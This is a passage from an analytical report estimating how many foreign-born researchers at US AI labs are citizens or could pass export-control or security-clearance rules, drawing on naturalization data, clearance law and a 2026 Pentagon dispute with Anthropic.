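| 2012–2015 | 3 | 55% | 39% | 6% |
| 2008–2011 | 7 | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| 2004–2007 | 11 | 8% | 52% | 40% |
| 2000–2003 | 15 | 3% | 31% | 66% |

Corrigan and colleagues report lower percentages because they also count graduates who had left the country. For the oldest group, they report that 48 percent had naturalized. Among those who stayed, the share is 66 percent, which is the right figure for a lab's American offices because they employ only people in the country.

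If the share naturalized rose steadily between the last two rows, half of those who stayed had become citizens about 12 and a half years after the doctorate. Adding six years for the doctorate itself gives 18 or 19 years after arrival, slightly longer than the typical path above.

The 6 percent in the first row became citizens too early to have taken the usual route. They presumably married Americans or got green cards while they were students.

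The survey covers four groups at a single point in time. Each group faced different queues and rules, so the survey cannot show how quickly people who graduated in 2020 will naturalize. It also covers all of science and engineering, not just AI. But a survey by Aiken and colleagues, which most respondents took within about six years of finishing an AI doctorate, gives a similar result for recent graduates. Of its 254 respondents, 112 were born abroad, and the published totals imply that only three to six of those 112 (3 to 5 percent) were US citizens.

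A young AI workforce can be early in the process of becoming citizens. In the same survey, 72 percent of non-citizens working in the United States were on temporary visas and 28 percent had green cards, roughly the reverse of the ratio among all computer scientists with American doctorates.

### China, India and Europe

No more than 7 percent of a year's green cards can go to people from one country, and the government assigns applicants to a country by where they were born. A researcher born in Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen still waits in the Chinese queue.

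**China.** Corrigan and colleagues found that Chinese graduates followed about the same path as other foreign graduates. Most of those who stayed had green cards within about six years of the doctorate, and most eventually naturalized. About two-fifths of the people in the table's oldest group were Chinese, so the overall rates are a reasonable guide to the rates for Chinese graduates. They may naturalize more slowly in the first few years, since only about 4 percent of the Chinese graduates from 2012 to 2015 who stayed were citizens.

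For Indians, the delay comes before the green card. Among graduates from 2004 to 2007, 12 percent of Indians were still on temporary visas in 2017, compared with 5 percent of Chinese. Those figures predate most of the current queue. By 2021, more than 380,000 Indians with approved applications were waiting for green cards, and all of them had applied in 2010 or later. After getting green cards, Indians take a median of 5.9 years to become citizens, one of the shortest times for any large group, according to the Migration Policy Institute.

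Corrigan and colleagues cite a projection that Chinese people who applied for green cards in the two main employment categories in 2020 would wait more than a decade, and Indians more than 80 years. An average lab researcher would probably wait much less, because people of extraordinary ability have a separate and usually shorter queue. Applicants who use the national-interest route still wait in one of the two main categories.

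European researchers rarely face a long queue for a green card, and more of them may come straight to a job. But they take longer to naturalize after getting one, with a median of seven or eight years, which roughly offsets the time saved earlier.

### Why some who qualify do not naturalize

Neither China nor India allows dual citizenship. A Chinese researcher who becomes an American loses Chinese citizenship and needs permission to return for a long stay, which matters to someone with aging parents there. India offers former citizens a status called Overseas Citizen of India, which lets them live and work there indefinitely but not vote or buy farmland. The Migration Policy Institute also lists the loss of property and other rights in the home country among the reasons people delay naturalizing.

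Fear of the government can delay naturalization or speed it up. *Impeding or Accelerating Assimilation* (2020) notes that some immigrants avoid applying because they would have to reveal information about others in their household, while others hurry to naturalize when enforcement makes their position less certain. NPR's *2025 was one of most volatile years ever for U.S. naturalizations* (2026) describes a man from Mexico who put off applying for years, partly because he worried about losing his "Mexicanness." He applied in February 2025, after 15 years in the country, because he and his partner wanted to be sure they could live in the same place.

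A green card is also enough for most researchers. Corrigan and colleagues say that the main professional benefit of citizenship is access to defense and government jobs, which researchers at private labs have had little reason to want. Only about eight of the 19 green-card holders in Aiken and colleagues' survey planned to apply for citizenship, though some of the others were undecided and the sample is very small.

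A clearance requirement would change this incentive. In the oldest group in the table, 31 percent of those who stayed still had green cards, and most of them had probably held one for more than five years. If half of these green-card holders became citizens, the group's citizen share would rise from 66 to about 82 percent, perhaps within a year. The effect would be much smaller at a young lab, where few green-card holders would have held their cards long enough to apply.

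### A cohort model

If researchers are grouped by how long ago they arrived, the citizen share of a lab's foreign-born staff is:

**citizen share = sum over all groups of (fraction of staff in the group × fraction of that group who have naturalized)**

The next table lists the inputs. The first two columns of percentages describe two invented labs, one where the median foreign-born researcher arrived eight years ago and one where the median researcher arrived fifteen years ago. The last three columns are assumed naturalization rates.

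| Years since arrival | Young lab's staff | Older lab's staff | Naturalized, China | Naturalized, India | Naturalized, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 26% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5–9 | 40% | 15% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| 10–14 | 20% | 30% | 19% | 4% | 25% |
| 15–19 | 10% | 25% | 44% | 19% | 45% |
| 20 or more | 4% | 25% | 70% | 44% | 60% |

The Chinese rates come from Corrigan and colleagues' counts, with six years added for the doctorate and linear interpolation to fill the gaps. The 70 percent in the last row is a guess, set a little above the 66 percent for people who had arrived about 21 years earlier. The Indian rates are the Chinese ones delayed by five years, which moves each figure down one row. Five years is a compromise between the modest delays in the 2017 data and the very long ones in the projections. The European rates are the least certain, because they rest only on the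 general pattern that Europeans get green cards sooner but are slower to apply for citizenship.

For Chinese researchers at the young lab, the calculation is:

(0.26 × 0) + (0.40 × 4) + (0.20 × 19) + (0.10 × 44) + (0.04 × 70) = 12.6 percent

| Origin | Citizens at the young lab | Citizens at the older lab |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13% | 35% |
| India | 4% | 17% |
| Europe | 15% | 35% |
| Mixed staff | 12% | 32% |

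The last row assumes that 55 percent of the foreign-born staff are from China, 15 percent from India and 30 percent from Europe or countries with similar rates. This is close to the mix in the recent conference data.

Whether foreign-born researchers are citizens depends more on how long they have been in the country than on where they came from. A Chinese researcher at the older lab is nearly three times as likely to be a citizen as one at the younger lab. Once time in the country is taken into account, Chinese and European researchers differ very little, and only Indian researchers have a noticeably longer delay.

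None of the labs publishes its researchers' arrival dates, so it is uncertain which column fits which company. Someone who came for a doctorate at 23 and is now 31 arrived eight years ago, which seems a plausible median for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Google's longer-established American teams may be closer to the older lab.

Changing either of two assumptions could substantially change the young lab's 12 percent. The first is that everyone arrived as an adult. Children with green cards can become citizens when a parent naturalizes, so most people who came as small children, like Kwon in the earlier example, are probably citizens by the time a lab hires them. If they make up a tenth of the foreign-born staff and 90 percent of them are citizens, the lab's figure rises to 20 percent.

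The model also assumes that Chinese researchers still get green cards as quickly as they did before 2017. If they now face the same five-year delay as Indians in the model, the share of foreign-born researchers who are citizens falls to 8 percent at the young lab and 22 percent at the older one. Under these assumptions, roughly 8 to 20 percent of a young lab's foreign-born researchers are citizens.

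Emigration is a smaller complication. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, traced graduates through their publications and found that 20 to 30 percent of those with AI-related doctorates left the United States within 15 years. Many of them were probably foreign nationals. The model doesn't need a separate term for them because both sets of inputs describe people still in the country. But if more people now leave because they are tired of waiting for a green card, the share of citizens among those who remain will be higher than the model predicts, even if people naturalize no faster.

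### Hiring and the age of the group

If the young lab hired no more immigrants and lost none, everyone in the model would move down one row in five years, and the citizen share of its foreign-born staff would rise from 12 to 26 percent, by a little under 3 points a year.

Hiring can quickly cancel this out. Immigrants who have just finished an American doctorate have usually been in the country for five to nine years, and in the model only about 5 percent of them are citizens. If the young lab doubled its foreign-born staff by hiring these new graduates, the share who are citizens would fall from 12 to 8 percent. Hiring from the older lab instead would raise it to 22 percent. Anthropic's payroll grew more than fivefold in less than two years, so where its recent hires came from probably matters much more than the aging of its original staff.

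Immigration policy can also change the citizen share by changing how many immigrants a lab hires. Suppose the young lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 are foreign-born. If 72 of those have naturalized, the lab has 472 citizens, or 47 percent. It then hires 200 people. If 120 of them are immigrants who have just finished doctorates and the rest are Americans, the citizen share falls to 46 percent. If only 60 are immigrants, it rises to 51 percent. Halving the immigrant share of new hires therefore changes the citizen share of the whole staff by only five percentage points at first.

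That calculation assumes the lab can find 60 more Americans who are as good. If it cannot, its citizen share might rise because the lab is smaller than it would have been.

### Fewer arrivals in 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the last year. However, the report's mobility chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

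Net flow can fall sharply even if arrivals stay the same. If 1,000 people arrive each month and 675 leave, the net flow is 325. If departures rise to 974, it falls to 26. Fewer arrivals raise the share of researchers who are citizens slowly, but more departures can raise it immediately if most of those leaving are not citizens.

The data also leave out talent located in China, the largest source of foreign researchers at American institutions, so they may miss many people who move from there. The flows are small compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Stanford HAI counts in the United States. If the figures are monthly averages, even the 2022 peak added less than 2 percent a year to that total.

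Other evidence points to a decline that began earlier. According to the Institute for Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration*, the share of foreign students who apply for another immigration status after finishing an American degree has fallen by more than 30 percent since 2007. Carnegie's conference counts also show more Chinese graduates staying in China. A fall in student arrivals takes years to affect lab staff, because students who decide against an American doctorate in 2026 would not have applied to the labs until around 2032. Restrictions on hiring from abroad affect staffing much sooner.

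The $100,000 H-1B fee is one of those restrictions, and its legal status is confusing. The June 2026 ruling against it came in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). On July 24, an appeals court refused the administration's request to put the ruling on hold (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

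In September the administration renewed the fee anyway and added further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). As of late September 2026, the order was still formally in place, but the courts had blocked the fee. *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (Bureaucracy Times 2026), a blog post, reports that the Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary regulatory process, which could avoid some of the legal objections to a proclamation.

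Either fee would probably have little effect on a lab's citizen share in the next few years, since the labs can easily afford it. The original fee also mostly didn't apply to graduates already in the country on student visas.

Delays in naturalization itself could matter about as much. The National Partnership for New Americans (2026) reports that the average application took 6.1 months in the last year of the Biden administration. During the first Trump administration, the median wait rose from 5.2 months in fiscal year 2016 to 10 months in 2019. Another five-month increase would lower the citizen share of the young lab's foreign-born staff by only about one percentage point.

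Denials of naturalization applications rose almost 17 percent in 2025, according to the New Americans Campaign (2026), although more than 750,000 people became citizens. Researchers with doctorates are unlikely to fail the English or civics test, so the increase probably affects them less than other applicants. For most of them, the wait for a green card is a larger obstacle than the risk of denial.

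## Export controls, clearances and who may have access

If the government restricted who could work at a lab, the number of researchers who could stay would depend partly on the rule it chose. Export controls allow access for green-card holders, but a citizens-only rule would exclude them. A clearance requirement would also exclude them, and every researcher who is a citizen would have to undergo an investigation.

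The table shows how these rules treat each legal group. It has an extra row for refugees and people with asylum, whom export law counts as US persons even before they get green cards.

| Legal group | Export controls | Citizens-only rule | Clearance requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-born citizens | Access | Access | Access if the investigation goes well |
| Naturalized citizens | Access | Access | Access if the investigation goes well |
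| Permanent residents | Access | No access | No access, with rare exceptions |
| Refugees and people with asylum | Access | No access | No access, with rare exceptions |
| Temporary visa holders | May need a license | No access | No access, with rare exceptions |

Of the three hypothetical researchers introduced earlier, Okafor, who has a green card, meets only the export-control requirement. Lin and Hale are citizens, so they can also be investigated for a clearance.

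### Deemed exports

Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export." If a company would need a license to send the technology to India, it generally needs one to show it to an Indian engineer on an H-1B visa in San Francisco.

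The Commerce rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher from Shanghai who has become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian under them, though not in the green-card queue. The State Department's rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), also consider every past citizenship, so the researcher still counts as Chinese under ITAR.

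These rules restrict particular technology, so a foreign person can do most jobs at a lab without a license. But an AI model can produce controlled information on request. Just Security argues that some outputs of frontier models already count as controlled technology, depending on what the user asks for and gets. The risk is highest for staff who work with unreleased models, which are typically more capable and less restricted than the public versions. Someone who tests whether a model can help design a chemical weapon might receive controlled information by running the test.

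When a role needs a license, the company applies separately for each person and includes a résumé, which officials read for signs that the person might pass the technology on. Officials can attach conditions to an approval. Until they decide, the company has to keep the employee away from the controlled work.

A foreign person's access depends heavily on nationality. Exceptions in the Commerce rules let nationals of partner countries see certain controlled technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under ITAR, the policy is to deny licenses for them. A British and a Chinese researcher on the same kind of visa can therefore have very different access.

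### The restriction of June 2026

The Commerce Department's June 12, 2026 letter to Anthropic went well beyond an ordinary deemed-export rule. It covered two entire models, regardless of what a user asked them to do, and required licenses for foreign persons of every nationality, including British as well as Chinese researchers.

This restriction prompted The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, whose full headline refers to a feared crackdown on foreign AI talent. Anthropic's foreign-person employees lost access to the two models because of the letter, though it didn't require the company to dismiss anyone.

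A lab can identify the US persons among its staff much more easily than among its customers, though not perfectly. Everyone who starts a job in the United States must indicate on a federal form whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or another non-citizen with permission to work. The last category includes both engineers with asylum, who are US persons, and engineers on H-1B visas, who are not. A lab that relied on the form alone would deny access to some people whom the law allows to have it.

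The two sides negotiated a resolution over the next two weeks, but Just Security points out that it covered only those two models. The department could therefore send a similar letter about another model or to another lab. The resolution set no general rule that companies could use to determine in advance when their foreign staff need a license.

### What the agencies say about vetting

Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have dealt with deemed exports for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists six elements of such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

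The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which administers ITAR, likewise advises companies with military technical data to screen foreign-person employees who work with it. Section 126.18 of ITAR lists "substantive contacts" with certain countries as signs of risk to look for. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The section does not bar people for their nationality alone.

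Section 126.18 applies mainly to foreign companies that employ people from third countries and already have approval to receive American military technology. An American lab could ask its own employees the same questions, but satisfactory answers would not replace a license.

Just Security proposes adapting this guidance to AI by matching the depth of vetting to the harm an employee could do:

- Most employees would go through a check of their legal status and a search of government watch lists.
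- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous biological or hacking skills, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or switch off its safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks afterward.

The tiers are Just Security's own suggestion, though the SL5 Task Force, which writes security standards for AI, has proposed something similar. Just Security also recommends that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Ordinary access logs record who opened a file, so they are little help when a model generates controlled information in response to a prompt.

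California law makes deeper checks harder to carry out. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the employee ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't give a job candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could do the sensitive part of the check and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state procedures for specified roles.

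Federal help would also address a weakness in private vetting. A private investigator can confirm that someone has parents in Chengdu but can't see intelligence files that might show whether anyone has approached them. Without those files, a lab would have to rely heavily on what its employees chose to disclose.

### A citizens-only rule

A citizens-only rule would be simple to apply, because a passport or naturalization certificate proves citizenship. It would differ from export controls mainly by excluding green-card holders. That would matter less at a lab staffed mostly by recent graduates, few of whom have green cards yet, than at one with older staff.

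A lab normally could not adopt a citizens-only rule on its own. Federal law forbids most employers to favor citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders in hiring or firing, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that the company had turned away refugees and people with asylum and wrongly cited export law as the reason. The department dropped the case in 2025.

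The law protects people on temporary visas much less. They cannot bring this kind of claim about their citizenship status, although other laws forbid discrimination by national origin. Green-card holders can lose their protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Even without a new rule, a nervous company might therefore decline to hire H-1B workers, but it would need the government's backing to remove someone like Okafor.

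### What a clearance requires

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the basic conditions for access to classified information. It limits clearances to citizens, with one narrow exception. The government must investigate the applicant's history and find evidence that the applicant is loyal, honest, of sound judgment and free of conflicting allegiances. Officials must resolve any remaining doubts in favor of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

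Naturalized citizens are eligible for clearances on the same terms as people born as citizens. The order sets no waiting period after naturalization and forbids discrimination by national origin. Lin could have applied in 2023, the year Lin became a citizen, if an employer had needed Lin to do classified work.

Nobody can apply for a clearance simply to have one. The federal rules for contractors (32 CFR part 117) require a company to get a facility clearance before its staff can work with classified material. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. Officials then examine its ownership and any foreign control, and some of its senior managers must be US citizens with clearances.

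A facility clearance covers the company but does not clear the rest of its employees. The company can request clearances for employees who need classified information for a particular contract, but it may not build up a reserve of cleared people for later. Cleared employees may see only the classified information their jobs require. Under current rules, a lab that feared a government takeover therefore could not protect itself by getting its whole research staff cleared in advance.

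The government would also need a legal basis for treating a lab's research as classified. Its general power to classify covers information that it owns, controls or has someone produce for it. This usually excludes a private company's method for training a chatbot. Nationalizing the lab would change that, as would a contract for the lab to train its models for the government. Without either, requiring every researcher to hold a clearance would probably need a new law.

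Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. The Department of Energy issues its own clearances for this material. A Q clearance involves about the same investigation as a Top Secret clearance and can give access to the most sensitive weapons data. The L clearance resembles a Secret clearance and gives access to much less. Most researchers would never need either, but those who test whether a model reveals nuclear secrets might, since they need to recognize a correct answer.

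### The exception for non-citizens

A non-citizen cannot hold a clearance but can, in rare cases, get a Limited Access Authorization. The executive order allows one when an agency has compelling reasons and the person has special expertise. Under the contractor rules, the work must also urgently need that expertise, and no suitable citizen can be readily available. Each authorization applies to a single project or contract, so it does not carry over when the person changes jobs.

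On paper, this describes a star AI researcher rather well. The limits would keep most of them out all the same:

- **Level.** The ceiling is Secret. Holders may not see Top Secret material, intelligence information or restricted data about nuclear weapons.
- **Country.** They may see only information that the United States is willing to release to their own government.
- **History.** Investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life.

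The country limit alone practically rules out Chinese citizens, since the United States doesn't share classified information of this kind with China. A British citizen would have a much better chance. An Indian citizen's chances would depend on what the United States was willing to share with India about that project.

The ten-year requirement is a problem for people who arrived recently. If a researcher came from Tehran for a doctorate eight years ago, the ten years include two in Iran that American investigators can't check, whereas two years in London would cause little trouble.

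Very few of these authorizations seem to exist, but the government publishes no regular count. In the 2010s, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported to Congress how many people held clearances, by level and type of employer, but did not count non-citizens with limited access separately. An estimate for a lab should probably assume no such authorizations, or a handful for staff from close allies. If the government badly wanted to keep a lab's foreign staff, the president could loosen the conditions by amending the executive order that sets them.

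### Denials and waiting times

Most people who complete the clearance process are approved. In the intelligence director's reports from the 2010s, denial rates ranged from close to zero at some intelligence agencies to the high single digits at others. For defense contractors generally, a commonly quoted denial rate is 1 or 2 percent. The opening example's approval rate of nine in ten is therefore about what the strictest agencies reported.

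These rates probably make clearances look easier to get than they would be for a lab's researchers. They cover people who chose work that required a clearance and whom an employer thought worth sponsoring. Someone with a serious drug habit or a brother in the Chinese army tends not to apply, or withdraws before a decision, and a withdrawal doesn't count as a denial. If the government required clearances at a lab, it would be investigating people who had never expected to need one.

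Foreign ties are the most relevant reason for denial here. Under its guidelines, the government considers whether a relative, friend or investment abroad creates a heightened risk that someone could pressure or manipulate the applicant. The country matters a lot, so a mother in Shanghai raises more concern than a mother in Toronto. Applicants can address the concern by showing that the contact is slight or that their ties to the United States are much deeper. A second passport does not disqualify anyone by itself. The Defense Department publishes its judges' decisions in disputed contractor cases without the applicants' names. In those cases, naturalized citizens with close family in China have both won and lost, so Lin might get a clearance. No published denial rate covers applicants like Lin, so the overall rate is a poor guide for a lab with many of them.

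The process is also slow. In late 2024, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most applicants, took about eight months to complete a Top Secret case and four to five months for a Secret one, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. A 2004 law had set a target of 60 days. Waits can change a lot within a few years; in 2018 the backlog reached about 725,000 investigations.

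Contractors can sometimes begin work on an interim clearance, which officials grant after the early checks. Applicants with close family abroad are less likely to get one and more likely to be among the slowest tenth of cases. If a clearance rule took effect all at once, many naturalized researchers who would eventually pass could spend most of a year unable to do their jobs, and some would presumably take other jobs.

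### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic's staff

In March 2026 the Pentagon told a court that Anthropic's foreign employees were a security risk. The claim came up in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued on March 9.

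Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, then defended the designation in written declarations. JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks* quotes him as saying that Anthropic employs "a large number of foreign nationals" to build and support its models, many of them from China. He argued that this increased the risk because the employees might comply with China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese citizens to assist state intelligence work.

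The quoted passage gives no number. Michael acknowledged that foreign staff may pose similar risks at other major labs working with the Pentagon, but he thought those labs' security practices and record of trustworthy behavior reduced the risks. He wrote that Anthropic was different because its leaders had shown that they wanted to block lawful military uses. His argument rests on distrust of the company's leaders at least as much as on where its engineers come from. The Pentagon would apparently have accepted the same workforce if it had trusted the leaders.

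Anthropic answered that cleared personnel had built its models for classified use. This reply and Michael's claim can both be true, because the reply covers only the people who handled the classified work, and Michael was concerned about everyone who builds the models. A few dozen cleared engineers could have adapted a model that several hundred uncleared colleagues, many of them foreign, had already trained.

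The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) supports part of Anthropic's account. Judge Rita Lin recorded as undisputed that the Pentagon's security agency had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude received the highest cloud-security approvals for unclassified government work. Agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Until shortly before the designation, Anthropic was the only company whose AI could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

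Anthropic's facility clearance shows that the government had been willing to give classified work to a lab that, like its rivals, recruited heavily abroad. Only the people who did the classified work needed clearances, and the company could still hire from anywhere for other jobs. The vetting for a facility clearance covers the company, its owners and its senior managers, so it does not show that Anthropic's foreign employees posed no risk.

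Lin's 59-page order of August 27 never mentions foreign staff. Michael's declarations, dated March 17 and 24, were in the record, but both came two weeks or more after the designation. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2. Lin describes it as concerning Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and the possibility of the company disabling or altering its models during a military operation.

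By the summer, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued mainly that it could not trust Anthropic to keep future versions free of sabotage. Lin set the designation aside, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and misused the statute.

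According to evidence in the case, Anthropic can't reach a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. An employee acting for China would therefore have to corrupt a model during training in a way that those tests missed. The order doesn't address the more obvious danger that an employee might steal the model. Stolen weights would be a loss to the United States whether or not the Pentagon was a customer.

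The government's conduct also suggests that it was not seriously alarmed about the workforce. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, news reports cited in the order described the National Security Agency starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Nothing indicates that the company had changed its staff in between.

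### The appeals

Lin's judgment did not end the dispute, because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes. The company had to challenge the designation under the other statute separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). In its brief, Anthropic argues that Congress wrote that statute to stop deliberate sabotage by hostile actors, and that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures.

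On September 25, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Clearinghouse's summary does not list foreign staff among the court's reasons.

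On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample.

In the California case, the government appealed in April against a temporary order that Lin had issued in March. That appeal was on hold while the Washington court decided, and it was still open in October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, whose summary was updated that month, mentions no separate appeal against the August judgment. Unless a higher court intervenes, Anthropic is free of one designation and still subject to the other. Neither designation requires it to remove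 foreign researchers.

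## Calculating how much of a lab could be cleared

If the government required every researcher at a lab to hold a clearance, the number who could stay would depend on how many were born in the United States, how many of the foreign-born have become citizens, and how many of those citizens would pass an investigation. For a lab whose foreign staff mostly arrived within the past decade, the best guesses for these inputs imply that about 39 percent of researchers could be cleared. The plausible range is wide, from about 18 to 60 percent, mostly because outsiders don't know how many of the researchers were born in the United States.

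### Where the staff come from

The table gives low, central and high estimates of each origin's share of a lab's research staff at American sites. Only the central column adds up to 100 percent.

| Origin | Low | Central | High | Evidence for the low, central and high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19% | 35% | 50% | 2025 conference count with the larger correction; federal surveys and the smaller correction; GPT-5 contributors |
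| China | 15% | 30% | 50% | GPT-5 contributors; earlier company hires; leaked Meta list |
| India | 7% | 12% | 19% | 2022 conference count; earlier company hires; national science and engineering workforce |
| Europe | 5% | 8% | 11% | Fry and Glennon's graduates; midpoint; 2019 conference count |
| Other | 12% | 15% | 20% | 2022 conference count; remainder; 2019 conference count |

China has the widest range, and its low value comes from OpenAI. The Economist analyzed the people credited with GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Published counts are otherwise lacking for labs other than Meta, and this one covers only China.

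The 15 percent is far below the 35 to 42 percent in the 2025 conference data. Missing records could explain some of the gap. If The Economist found no education records for half of the contributors but counted them in the total, the share among the rest would be 30 percent. The count also leaves out people from China who earned all their degrees elsewhere, and a product's credits may include staff who aren't researchers. But OpenAI may employ fewer Chinese graduates than the conference data suggests.

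The central value for China is close to an estimate from Fry and Glennon's data on earlier hires. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon together drew 47 percent of their hires from low- and middle-income Asia. Among all the study's graduates from that region, 69 percent had Chinese first degrees and 27 percent had Indian ones. If the four companies hired graduates from the region in the same proportions, about 32 percent of their hires were from China and 13 percent from India.

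The central value for India is slightly lower than 13 percent because the Carnegie Endowment found that India's share of top researchers fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The high value assumes that India supplies 29 percent of a lab's foreign-born staff, as it does in the national science and engineering workforce. That could be true of a lab where many engineers have no doctorate.

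The low values for India and "other" come from MacroPolo's 2022 edition, in which countries other than the United States and China account for 25 percent of researchers at US institutions. Dividing that 25 percent in the 2019 proportions gives 7 percent for India, 7 percent for Europe and 12 percent for everywhere else. Europe's low value is below 7 percent because only about 5 percent of Fry and Glennon's graduates had European first degrees.

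The central value for the United States, 35 percent, falls between two estimates. Federal surveys suggest that 63 percent of doctoral staff in a lab's likely mix of fields are foreign-born, which leaves 37 percent, and the smaller correction to the 2025 conference count gives 68 percent, which leaves 32 percent. The high value is the share that would remain at OpenAI if 15 percent of its researchers were from China and the other foreign groups had their central shares. It is above the 41 percent implied by the 2019 figure that Hu reported for computer scientists with doctorates, but a lab also employs engineers without doctorates, who are more often American.

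### Correcting the conference counts

The low value for the United States depends on the larger correction for the undergraduate proxy, which subtracts 2 points from the share with foreign first degrees and divides by 0.79:

- **2022 conference:** (63 − 2) / 0.79 ≈ 77 percent foreign-born
- **2025 conference:** (66 − 2) / 0.79 ≈ 81 percent foreign-born

The smaller correction, which allows for the different response rates in Fry and Glennon's survey, gives only 66 and 68 percent.

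The larger figures could easily be too high for a lab. Chinese graduates made up 39 percent of the immigrants in Fry and Glennon's sample but between 54 and 64 percent of the researchers with foreign first degrees in the 2025 conference data. If Chinese researchers are more likely than others to come for graduate school, the proxy misses a smaller share of immigrants at the conference than it did in the survey. If it caught 90 percent of them instead of 81, the 2025 figure would be 73 percent. Author lists also raise the foreign share by including overseas staff and leaving out most engineers without doctorates.

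Other errors make the corrected figures too low. The figures still miss people who immigrated as small children, and they combine companies with universities, which have hired a smaller share of foreign graduates.

The federal surveys put the foreign-born share of computer scientists with doctorates at around 60 percent, which is a reason to doubt the 81 percent figure. A lab could be well above the national average, as Meta's superintelligence team probably was, but a 20-point difference across a whole research staff would be surprising. The 81 percent figure is therefore only the upper limit for the foreign-born share.

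The correction also can't be split by country, because the conference data don't include the origins of the immigrants it adds. The values for China, India and Europe based on first degrees are therefore probably a little low.

### The formula and its bounds

The clearable share is:

**clearable share = sum over all origin groups of (share of staff × fraction who are citizens × fraction of those citizens who would be cleared)**

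For people born in the United States, the second term is 1. For the foreign-born groups, it is the fraction who have naturalized.

Nobody publishes the third term for naturalized researchers, but two extreme assumptions give upper and lower bounds on the result. The upper bound assumes that every citizen would be cleared. The lower bound assumes that all naturalized citizens and a small fraction of US-born citizens would be denied clearance.

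A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are US-born, 400 are from China, 100 from India and 200 from elsewhere. These round numbers are illustrative. The lower bound assumes that 95 percent of the US-born researchers would be cleared.

| Origin | Staff | Citizens | Number of citizens | Cleared, lower bound | Cleared, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 100% | 300 | 285 | 300 |
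| China | 400 | 15% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| India | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Elsewhere | 200 | 30% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **430** | **285** | **430** |

Between 28.5 and 43 percent of this lab could be cleared. In either case, the 570 researchers who are not citizens could not be cleared, with rare exceptions.

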